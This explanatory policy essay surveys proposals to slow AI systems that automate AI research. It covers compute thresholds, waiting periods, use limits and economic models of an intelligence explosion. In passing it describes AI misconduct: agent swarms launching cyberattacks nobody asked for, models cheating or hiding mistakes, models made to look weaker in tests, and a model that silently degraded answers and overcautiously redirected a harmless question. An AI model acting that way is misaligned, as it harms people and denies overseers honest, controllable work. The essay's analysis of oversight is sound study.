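Forethought's note gives two ways to turn the proposal into law. Under a permission system, a company would have to apply before starting any run above the compute threshold. The project would approve the run if it trusted the company and the company agreed to accept oversight and not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Under a plain prohibition, it would be illegal to use more compute than the threshold to make a system that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research, but companies would not have to apply before a run. MacAskill considers the permission system more restrictive but less risky.

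The permission system lets the authorities refuse before the model exists. The prohibition depends on deterrence and on catching a violation in time, though MacAskill would also have the project audit models' capabilities at intervals during training, or require companies to employ its supervisors. He thinks few companies would take the risk, because they would probably fail to hide the work, could lose the right to train models or see their staff go to prison, and could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research.

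The wording also differs in that the company's promise under the permission system covers what it tries to do, while the prohibition covers what the finished AI system can do, whatever the company intended. MacAskill does not discuss this difference.

Under the draft treaty attached to the Forethought plan, member states would allow training above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the developer was not giving the model the capability to meaningfully automate AI research and development. The project could change the threshold as methods improved. The draft is still rough. In his summary of the plan, MacAskill instead writes that members would ban all frontier training outside the project, which is the blanket rule he argues against in his other note.

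Neither note defines "meaningfully automate". MacAskill argues that the rule could work anyway, because financial fraud is illegal even though the law cannot specify every form of it. The comparison supports the modest point that a vague law can deter a few rich companies with a lot to lose, but it makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Courts have built up the meaning of fraud over centuries of cases, and they normally require proof that the accused meant to deceive. A treaty on AI research would start without any cases, and its members, including rivals with opposing interests in the definition, would have to agree on what the words meant.

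### What the rule would encourage

Besides the restrictions on research, Forethought's note lists capabilities that governments should promote because they would help people respond to rapid change. MacAskill calls these "artificial wisdom". They include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, help in finding trades and treaties that benefit both sides, and rapid education for decision-makers. Governments could support them with grants, prizes, or promises to buy a certain amount of access once a system reaches a set standard. The international project could also build some of them itself.

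MacAskill hopes these systems would become superhuman before more dangerous ones arrive, so that officials could keep up for longer during an intelligence explosion. Countries outside the project would get useful AI and have less reason to build their own AI industry. He also expects companies to accept this approach more readily than a blanket ban. It helps if a rival has some of these capabilities too. If the United States and a competitor both had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties, both would gain. This is less clearly true of forecasting, which a rival could also use to plan a confrontation.

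MacAskill compares the forecasting systems he hopes for to the narrow superhuman programs that play chess and Go, but forecasting is harder to separate from research ability than this comparison suggests. A chess program needs to know only about chess, while a good forecaster of politics or technology needs broad knowledge and strong general reasoning, which are also most of what a researcher needs. MacAskill also wants the forecasters to predict which capabilities further AI progress will soon bring. A system that could do this well might also predict which experiments were worth running, and choosing experiments is much of a researcher's job.

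### Four training runs

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁷ FLOP, as in the draft treaty, and inspectors count each model's compute from the start of its training. The table shows how four runs would be treated under a rule based on the developer's aim and under one based on what the model can do.

| Run | Training compute | If the rule judges aim | If the rule judges ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Allowed, if the aim is medicine | Allowed, unless it can help make a pathogen |
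| Coding assistant | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Allowed, if the aim is ordinary software | Probably forbidden |
| Small fine-tune that adds research skill | 10²³ FLOP, on a model that took 9 × 10²⁶ | Allowed, because the total is below the threshold | Allowed, because the total is below the threshold |
| General chatbot | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Allowed | Forbidden once it is good enough at research |

Of these cases, the selective approach handles the protein model best. A general cap would stop it unless the authorities granted an exemption, even though it cannot write training code. But a model that designs proteins for drugs might also help design a toxin or a more dangerous virus, and inspectors would need biologists to judge that. A smaller model built specifically to design pathogens would escape the rule altogether, because the monopoly applies only to runs that meet both conditions. Aguirre would deal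 with such models separately, and suggests that an expert virology system should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and cannot act on its own.

The coding assistant is a harder case because machine learning engineering is a kind of software engineering. A good assistant for a bank or a games studio can also write training code, find out why a training run failed and make programs faster. Its developer could honestly say that it was aiming at the general software market, then give the assistant to its own engineers to speed up their work on the next model. MacAskill's rule names engineering as well as research, so if systems are judged by ability, it would prohibit any sufficiently good coding assistant, and these are among the most useful kinds of AI. He expects that companies could still make large profits, but that would depend on how much they could earn without such assistants.

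The fine-tune is the only one of the four whose developer openly wants to automate AI research, and the only one the rule permits without conditions on both readings. Its 10²³ FLOP bring the total to 9.001 × 10²⁶, still under the threshold. If the original model had taken 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the answer would depend on how compute is counted. Aguirre would add the original model's compute to the fine-tune's and, for distillation, would likewise count the compute of the larger model that supplied the examples. If inspectors counted only the new run, they would record one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. Aguirre's method is clearly better here, but it cannot catch a fine-tune of a model that was legal and just below the threshold.

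A treaty could set a lower limit on further training that teaches research skills, much as the MIRI draft has a separate limit for post-training. This kind of training is easier to recognise than a general training run, because its examples and rewards would consist of research tasks, but it is also much easier to hide because it needs so few chips. Alternatively, a treaty could protect the original models. The MIRI draft requires that nobody can steal the international project's own models or realistically alter them into unsafe ones. Extending that requirement to every large permitted model would probably prevent companies from publishing their weights, making the selective option considerably less permissive than it appears.

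### Research skill that nobody aimed for

The general chatbot raises the most serious problem. Its developer trains it on a large share of the public internet, which includes machine learning papers, textbooks and code. In post-training, the developer rewards it for solving mathematics and programming problems, because customers want that. AI research relies mainly on the same skills, so the chatbot could become a capable researcher even if nobody at the company intended this.

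A rule about aims would allow this. A company that did want to automate its research could then evade the rule by training one model to be good at everything and getting the research skill as a by-product. To prove the company's real purpose, a regulator would need internal documents or evidence about the tasks it chose for training. Regulators also need to know how well models do research, but the rule would give companies a reason not to measure this, because a record of such tests would suggest that they cared about the result.

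A court could close part of this gap by treating an outcome as intended if the developer knew it was nearly certain. Every frontier company now knows that general training improves a model's research skills. But if that knowledge is enough to break the rule, the rule effectively restricts ability, and it would cover every sufficiently capable general model above the threshold.

The prohibition in Forethought's note and the approval clause in the draft treaty both use this wording, so the objection to "aimed at" does not defeat the proposal. However, this wording makes the proposal less selective. As general models get better, more of them will be able to do AI research, and companies will be able to train new ones above the threshold only if they can keep that ability out or remove it. If they cannot, the rule becomes a cap on general-purpose training with exemptions for specialised models.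 The rule may already be close to that point because AI is now used to build AI, though a court might require more before finding that a model meaningfully automated the work.

Even then, the rule would permit far more than the MIRI draft. Developers could train any kind of model up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which MIRI would ban training, and could go further with a protein or weather model. But the threshold would weaken as methods improve, just as a general cap does. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after four years a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a research model that once took 10²⁷. The rule would not apply to that run, even if its developer announced that it was building an automated researcher.

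In the summary of his note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill says he is uncertain whether the approach is technically feasible. He argues in the note that the benefits of helpful AI could justify accepting slightly more risk from dangerous AI. That is reasonable if the two can mostly be kept apart, but the added risk may not be slight if a small amount of further training can turn helpful AI into dangerous AI.

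Another note in the Forethought series uses capability thresholds in a way that depends less on precise definitions. When AI crossed a threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties about what came next. A false alarm would delay development by a month rather than block a useful product, so governments could set the threshold low. They would still have to decide what to restrict, and would have only a month to do so.

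## Limits on using AI to improve AI

Under a use limit, a company may build a model that is good at AI research and sell it to banks or hospitals, but it may not freely use that model to develop the next one. Unlike a capability ban, this would still allow general models that pick up research skill as a by-product, but someone would have to monitor how the company uses its own models day to day. Proposals of this kind became prominent in the second half of 2026 and range from a request for preparations to a call for immediate limits.

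### A request for tools, and a call for limits now

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

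The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this helped them attract so many senior names, since people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether the time to act has come. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he argues that a good slowdown would need diplomatic, technical and governance groundwork laid in advance, because there will be no time for it once the need arises, which could be quite soon. He also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who considers the statement too soft about the risk of extinction and doubts that security measures or oversight would help much once self-improvement began in earnest. The signatures are better evidence of worry at the top of these companies than of a majority view, since a count Mowshowitz quotes from shortly after publication put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9%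 of Google DeepMind's.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, went further in September and urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done", according to Brakel, who repeated the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. Brakel does not say who would decide when the research was done, or how much AI assistance companies could keep using in the meantime.

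The second omission matters a great deal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If so, banning all such help would roughly halve that pace. It would also forbid routine work that companies have done for years, such as having a model write code to filter training data.

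### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes temporarily restricting the newest models rather than particular research tasks. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given two reasons for slowing down in general. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

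The follow-up, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines five principles for a US law on frontier companies. The first three are risk assessments, mandatory outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. The fourth is a speed limit on self-improvement, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei regards self-improvement as a spectrum, from mundane uses such as data filtering to "full RSI", in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

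Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could not be used "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially. The developer could keep using its older models for the same work. An inspector would therefore only have to decide whether a model still in its waiting period had contributed to a project, rather than whether the project was automated. The rule still needs a definition of "significantly greater" and a way to distinguish work that enhances capabilities from other work.

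*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two forms that the fifth principle, pacing the frontier, could take. The government could limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and development, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until the developer has built matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers a limit on research computing. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. With a limit on computing, inspectors could at least measure how much a company uses.

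### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. It has promised that for the first 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not apply that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI ..." (quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

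This wording leaves a lot of work outside the limit. Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that staff can still use the new model for safety and security. They can also use older models for anything. The promise does not stop the company from starting to train the next model during the 14 days. It is less clear whether the new model may write training examples for its successor or grade the successor's answers. Either could make the successor more capable, but a company might call it production rather than research.

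Anthropic's promise also depends on what the research is "aimed at", while the law Amodei proposes would depend on whether anyone used the model to enhance capabilities. A safety project that unexpectedly produced a better training method would be consistent with the promise but might break the law.

Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. The Straits Times reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial cost, but Lifland estimates that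 the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models, but this does not restrict how its own staff use them. It did limit internal use, which is more relevant to AI research, when it held back the full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

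### How much time a wait buys

Häggström, a mathematician, supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would bring AI to the point where the company could no longer stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei wanted.

These sums assume that research stops during each wait. In practice the previous model keeps working, so the company loses only the difference between the two models. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then:

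delay per generation = wait × (1 − 1/r)

If the new model makes research 25% faster, r is 1.25. During a 60-day wait, the old model does work that the new one would have finished in 48 days, so the delay is 12 days. Over six generations, the delays add up to 72 days, compared with 360 days of waiting. A 14-day wait would delay research by under three days per generation, or about 17 days in all. The delay would approach the full length of the wait only if each new model were so much faster that it could do the old model's work from that period in almost no time.

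The formula is too simple for very rapid progress. If a new generation arrived every month, a company with a 60-day wait would have to do its research with models two generations old, and the gap would widen as progress sped up. This is the effect Amodei means when he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A 60-day wait limits the cycle of each model helping to build the next to six turns a year. A 90-day wait limits it to four, but a 14-day wait allows 26 and so hardly constrains it.

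The AI Futures Project has a model of AI progress that accounts for such feedback. Lifland used it to estimate the delay to two milestones, and Gould and Bostock used it to estimate the delay to superintelligence (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026).

| Estimate | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum over six generations | 84 days | 360 to 540 days |
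| Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait only) |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so neither confirms the other. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. They also assume the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Even so, the legal wait would gain only months, and Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not deliver the extra year or two.

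### Whether a short wait is worth having

Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is far too small to take seriously. He compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, then changed the 50 to 85 after the November essay. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so.

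The modelling supports Häggström on the size of the delay, since his estimate of 84 days is if anything too high. Whether Anthropic should stop alone is a separate question that depends on how likely catastrophe is, and on whether rivals a few months behind would slow down too or take the lead. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

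In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports parts of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. He agrees with Amodei that a federal act should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. He also agrees that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But he says Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic hopes its example will lead other companies to adopt a higher standard, but Mowshowitz considers that standard "woefully inadequate".

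One reason to start small is to give companies practice. To observe even a 14-day wait, a company has to decide which models count, keep them out of some projects but not others, and record who used them for what. If the records turn out to be useless, it is better to learn that during an experiment than after a treaty depends on them. Lifland values Anthropic's wait for this reason, and also calls the delay itself "non-negligible". A company acting alone can also wait two weeks more easily than three months. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed the July statement that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

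A wait also gives testers time with a model before it can affect its successor, a benefit not counted in the forecasts of delay. If a model tends to cheat or hide its mistakes, two weeks of testing might reveal the fault before the model has written any of its successor's training code. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting rule mainly for this purpose. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies of a model work together or when a task lasts for days.

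The length of the wait also affects whether one country could adopt it alone. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The legal wait would fit within that, though a five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead. An extra year or two would not fit unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips held it back. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement.

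### Which models have to wait, and from when

A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none "significantly" better than the last. If the law applied to any model that scored at least 10% higher on some measure than its predecessor, a company could raise the score by 4% at a time without triggering the rule. annawang's version would compare each new model with the last one to complete its wait. After three 4% steps, the newest model would score about 12.5% higher than that one and would have to wait.

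In the same proposal, the period would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. If the developer later changed the weights, the code would no longer match. Until the period ended, the developer could continue to train that version of the model but could use it only for safety testing. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for instance if another model was already causing damage and the new one could help stop it. annawang decided against also blocking the training of the next version, partly because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

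The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would begin the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that using a powerful model to build a stronger one is riskier than releasing it, so a company that cannot make the release safe should not attempt the research. Such a rule would also prevent a company from gaining a long lead through models that outsiders have never seen. However, it would give companies a reason to release dangerous models early. It would also have barred Anthropic from using its Mythos model for capability research at all, because the company decided not to release Mythos to the general public on account of its hacking ability, though Patel would presumably regard that as the right result.

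The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter version, under which only AI systems at least nine months old would be allowed to help with AI research. Nine months is three times the upper end of Amodei's range and might exceed the American lead.

### The exemption for safety research

Most versions of the wait let researchers use the newest model for at least some safety work. This exemption gives safety research a head start with every generation of models, which is much of the reason for waiting. Without it, safety researchers would still gain time, but they would have to work with older tools for as long as their colleagues did.

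Restricting automated capabilities research while allowing alignment research is difficult because the two require nearly the same skills. A model that studies why another model deceives its users has to write code, design experiments, train small networks and explain unexpected results, all of which capabilities researchers do too. The findings also overlap. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make models follow people's intentions, and the method helped turn language models into successful commercial products. A company that wanted to keep its newest model working on capabilities could describe much of that work as alignment, often without lying.

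*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that Anthropic made its Claude Fable 5 model less effective at requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development", such as help with pre-training or AI chip design. The post objects that the border between such development and other AI research, including much alignment research, is unclear. Anthropic first weakened the answers silently, but after a backlash it began openly switching these users to an older model instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. So a company can enforce a use limit with automatic filters, but the filters make mistakes. For example, another of Fable's filters was so cautious that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the older model.

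Some safety work is easier to exempt than the rest. Testing the new model does not require letting it work on anything else, and outside emergencies annawang's exemption covers only testing. Security work also seems fairly safe to exempt. According to Parekh, Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. Fixing those issues would do little to make the next model more capable. The loophole is mainly alignment research that changes how models are trained. A law could permit this work only on older models, but that would slow some of the research that the wait is supposed to help.

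### Limits on the growth of capability itself

The alternative is to limit how fast models improve, whether people or AI systems do the work. In its September paper on the intelligence explosion, GovAI lists a speed limit on capabilities growth as one way to constrain such an explosion, alongside safety requirements for continued development and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. Under a speed limit, regulators would not need to distinguish safety research from capability research, or human work from automated work. A company could automate all its research and still comply, as long as its models did not improve too quickly.

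Suppose regulators limited a company to tenfold growth each year, measured as the increase in its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If methods became three times as efficient, the company could use about 3.3 times as much compute as the year before. If automated research made methods ten times as efficient, the company could not increase its compute at all. Faster progress in methods would therefore reduce the compute allowed under this limit, whereas a fixed compute cap would become weaker. But regulators would have to measure the gain from better methods, and published estimates of it vary widely.

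Regulators could instead test the models directly. Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new measure of capability based on perplexity. Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts text, so a limit based on it could miss much of what post-training adds. Companies would also have a reason to make their models look weaker in tests. And because nobody can reliably predict what a large training run will produce, a company might accidentally exceed the limit and have to shelve an expensive model. A waiting period also depends on measuring capability, but regulators would need to know only whether a new model was significantly better than the last one, and a mistake would mean a few months' delay.

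## Whether automating AI research would sharply speed up progress

Forethought would single out AI research because it expects automation to make progress extremely fast. If that forecast is wrong, a waiting period or a ban on automated research would have real drawbacks and little benefit. The forecast goes back at least to 1965, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the AI tools researchers use today as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare them to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

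Good was too confident, because even full automation of AI research need not cause an explosion, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the automated researchers may run short of chips or data. Progress will accelerate only if improvements in AI speed up research enough to outweigh these obstacles.

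### A model of the feedback loop

Economists describe the loop with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given set of chips can do with it, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

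While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Suppose that λ = 1 and that the first doubling of A takes a year.

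| Doubling | β = 0.7 (r ≈ 1.43) | β = 1.3 (r ≈ 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Eleventh | 1.5 months | 8 years |
| Total for all doublings | 64 months | No limit |

With β = 0.7, each doubling takes about 19% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 5.3 times as long as the first, or 64 months if the first takes a year. Software cannot become infinitely good, so something outside the model would have to end the acceleration. With β = 1.3, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last.

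The model has no limit on how efficient software can become. It leaves out the chips experiments need, the months a large training run takes, the supply of data, and any tasks AI still cannot do. It also treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

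Even with r below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. GovAI's paper on the intelligence explosion, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has only thousands. Suppose duplicated effort and a shortage of chips limited the initial speedup in research to tenfold. With λ = 1 and β = 1.3, the pace would then decline. But if software had been improving threefold a year before automation, the first year would still bring about 4.4 years' worth of software progress, and research at the end of that year would be 2.3 times as fast as before automation.

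### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the period when people did nearly all the research. In the model, if software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, used this kind of comparison and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) built on that work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Tadepalli compares their figures with his own, with an estimate that Erdil and colleagues derived from chess programs, and with two estimates by Ho and Whitfill.

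| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

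Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because companies were buying many more chips for experiments in these years. Dividing by growth in staff alone, as Tadepalli's estimate does, counts progress that the chips made possible as the staff's.

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper replaces the single condition with two. AI has to run on less compute, so that a fixed stock of chips can support more automated researchers, and it has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only the share of tasks grows, the same chips have to handle more and more work.

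For the first condition, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives the 1.07 in the table. For the second, he uses METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do, and he attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software. The result is 3.45, well above the required 1. This estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate, but choosing a research direction might take an expert an hour and be harder to automate than a week of coding.

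When Tadepalli varied his inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are so poor. The efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

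Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, made research at least 15% more productive. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points and its staff came to report a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

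This suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, especially since staff probably overestimate their gains. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. For instance, if productivity had risen from two to four times its old level over the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

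### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden model both whether a software explosion would start and how long it would last. Besides r, their model includes the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel, and how far software is from its limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A year of progress here means as much as better software and more chips together produced in a year at recent rates, although in the model all of it would have to come from better software. More chips would speed up progress further.

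These odds apply once AI has fully automated the research, so they do not cover when that will happen. They also depend on uncertain values of r. Still, by these odds a large temporary burst is more likely than not, and ten years of progress in one year is fairly unlikely.

Other forecasters are more cautious. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing would speed up threefold by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Both groups answered before the rapid automation of 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic later gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, but his forecast is about automation and does not imply any particular speed of progress.

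Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. The staff can see results that outsiders cannot, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join such a company.

### Whether a shortage of chips would hold research back

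Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. If automation gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing for experiments. Sceptics therefore expect most of the extra labour to be wasted.

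That depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. An AI researcher might reject bad ideas sooner, or design a small test that reveals as much as a large one. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce chips with more labour. If it is below 1, the chips set a ceiling on research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what is needed for a software explosion when the number of chips is fixed:

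- If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed 1. With r = 1.2 and a weight of one half, the product is 0.6 and progress slows down.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. That would cause an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers, so Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible.

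They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a σ of 2.58, which means labour and computing can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for the growth of frontier models by counting experiments instead of operations. An experiment close to the frontier needs more computing power as those models grow, so its price rose faster than researchers' pay even as each operation became cheaper. In this version, σ comes out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

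The data are not enough to determine which version is right. If the first were correct, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely. The second is closer to how the companies work, but it depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

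Eth and Davidson accept that costly experiments and long training runs could slow progress, but they see possible workarounds. One is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict the result of a large run from one a thousandth of the size, they can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same compute. That gain would happen only once, however. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ceiling on progress would keep rising only if AI kept getting better at making such predictions.

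Tadepalli counts only the chips that run automated researchers and ignores those used for experiments. He therefore assumes that experiments are not a bottleneck, and his 49% would be lower if they were.

The supply of chips could also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which AI raises output and some of the proceeds pay for more research. AI might also improve the chips themselves, which Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats as a separate loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop, so a shortage of chips could delay an explosion without preventing it.

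### How much AI research AI already does

GovAI reports that AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic published the figure in September and described this as work that Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Tadepalli explains that the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic has not published the categories or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 26% includes the most important work.

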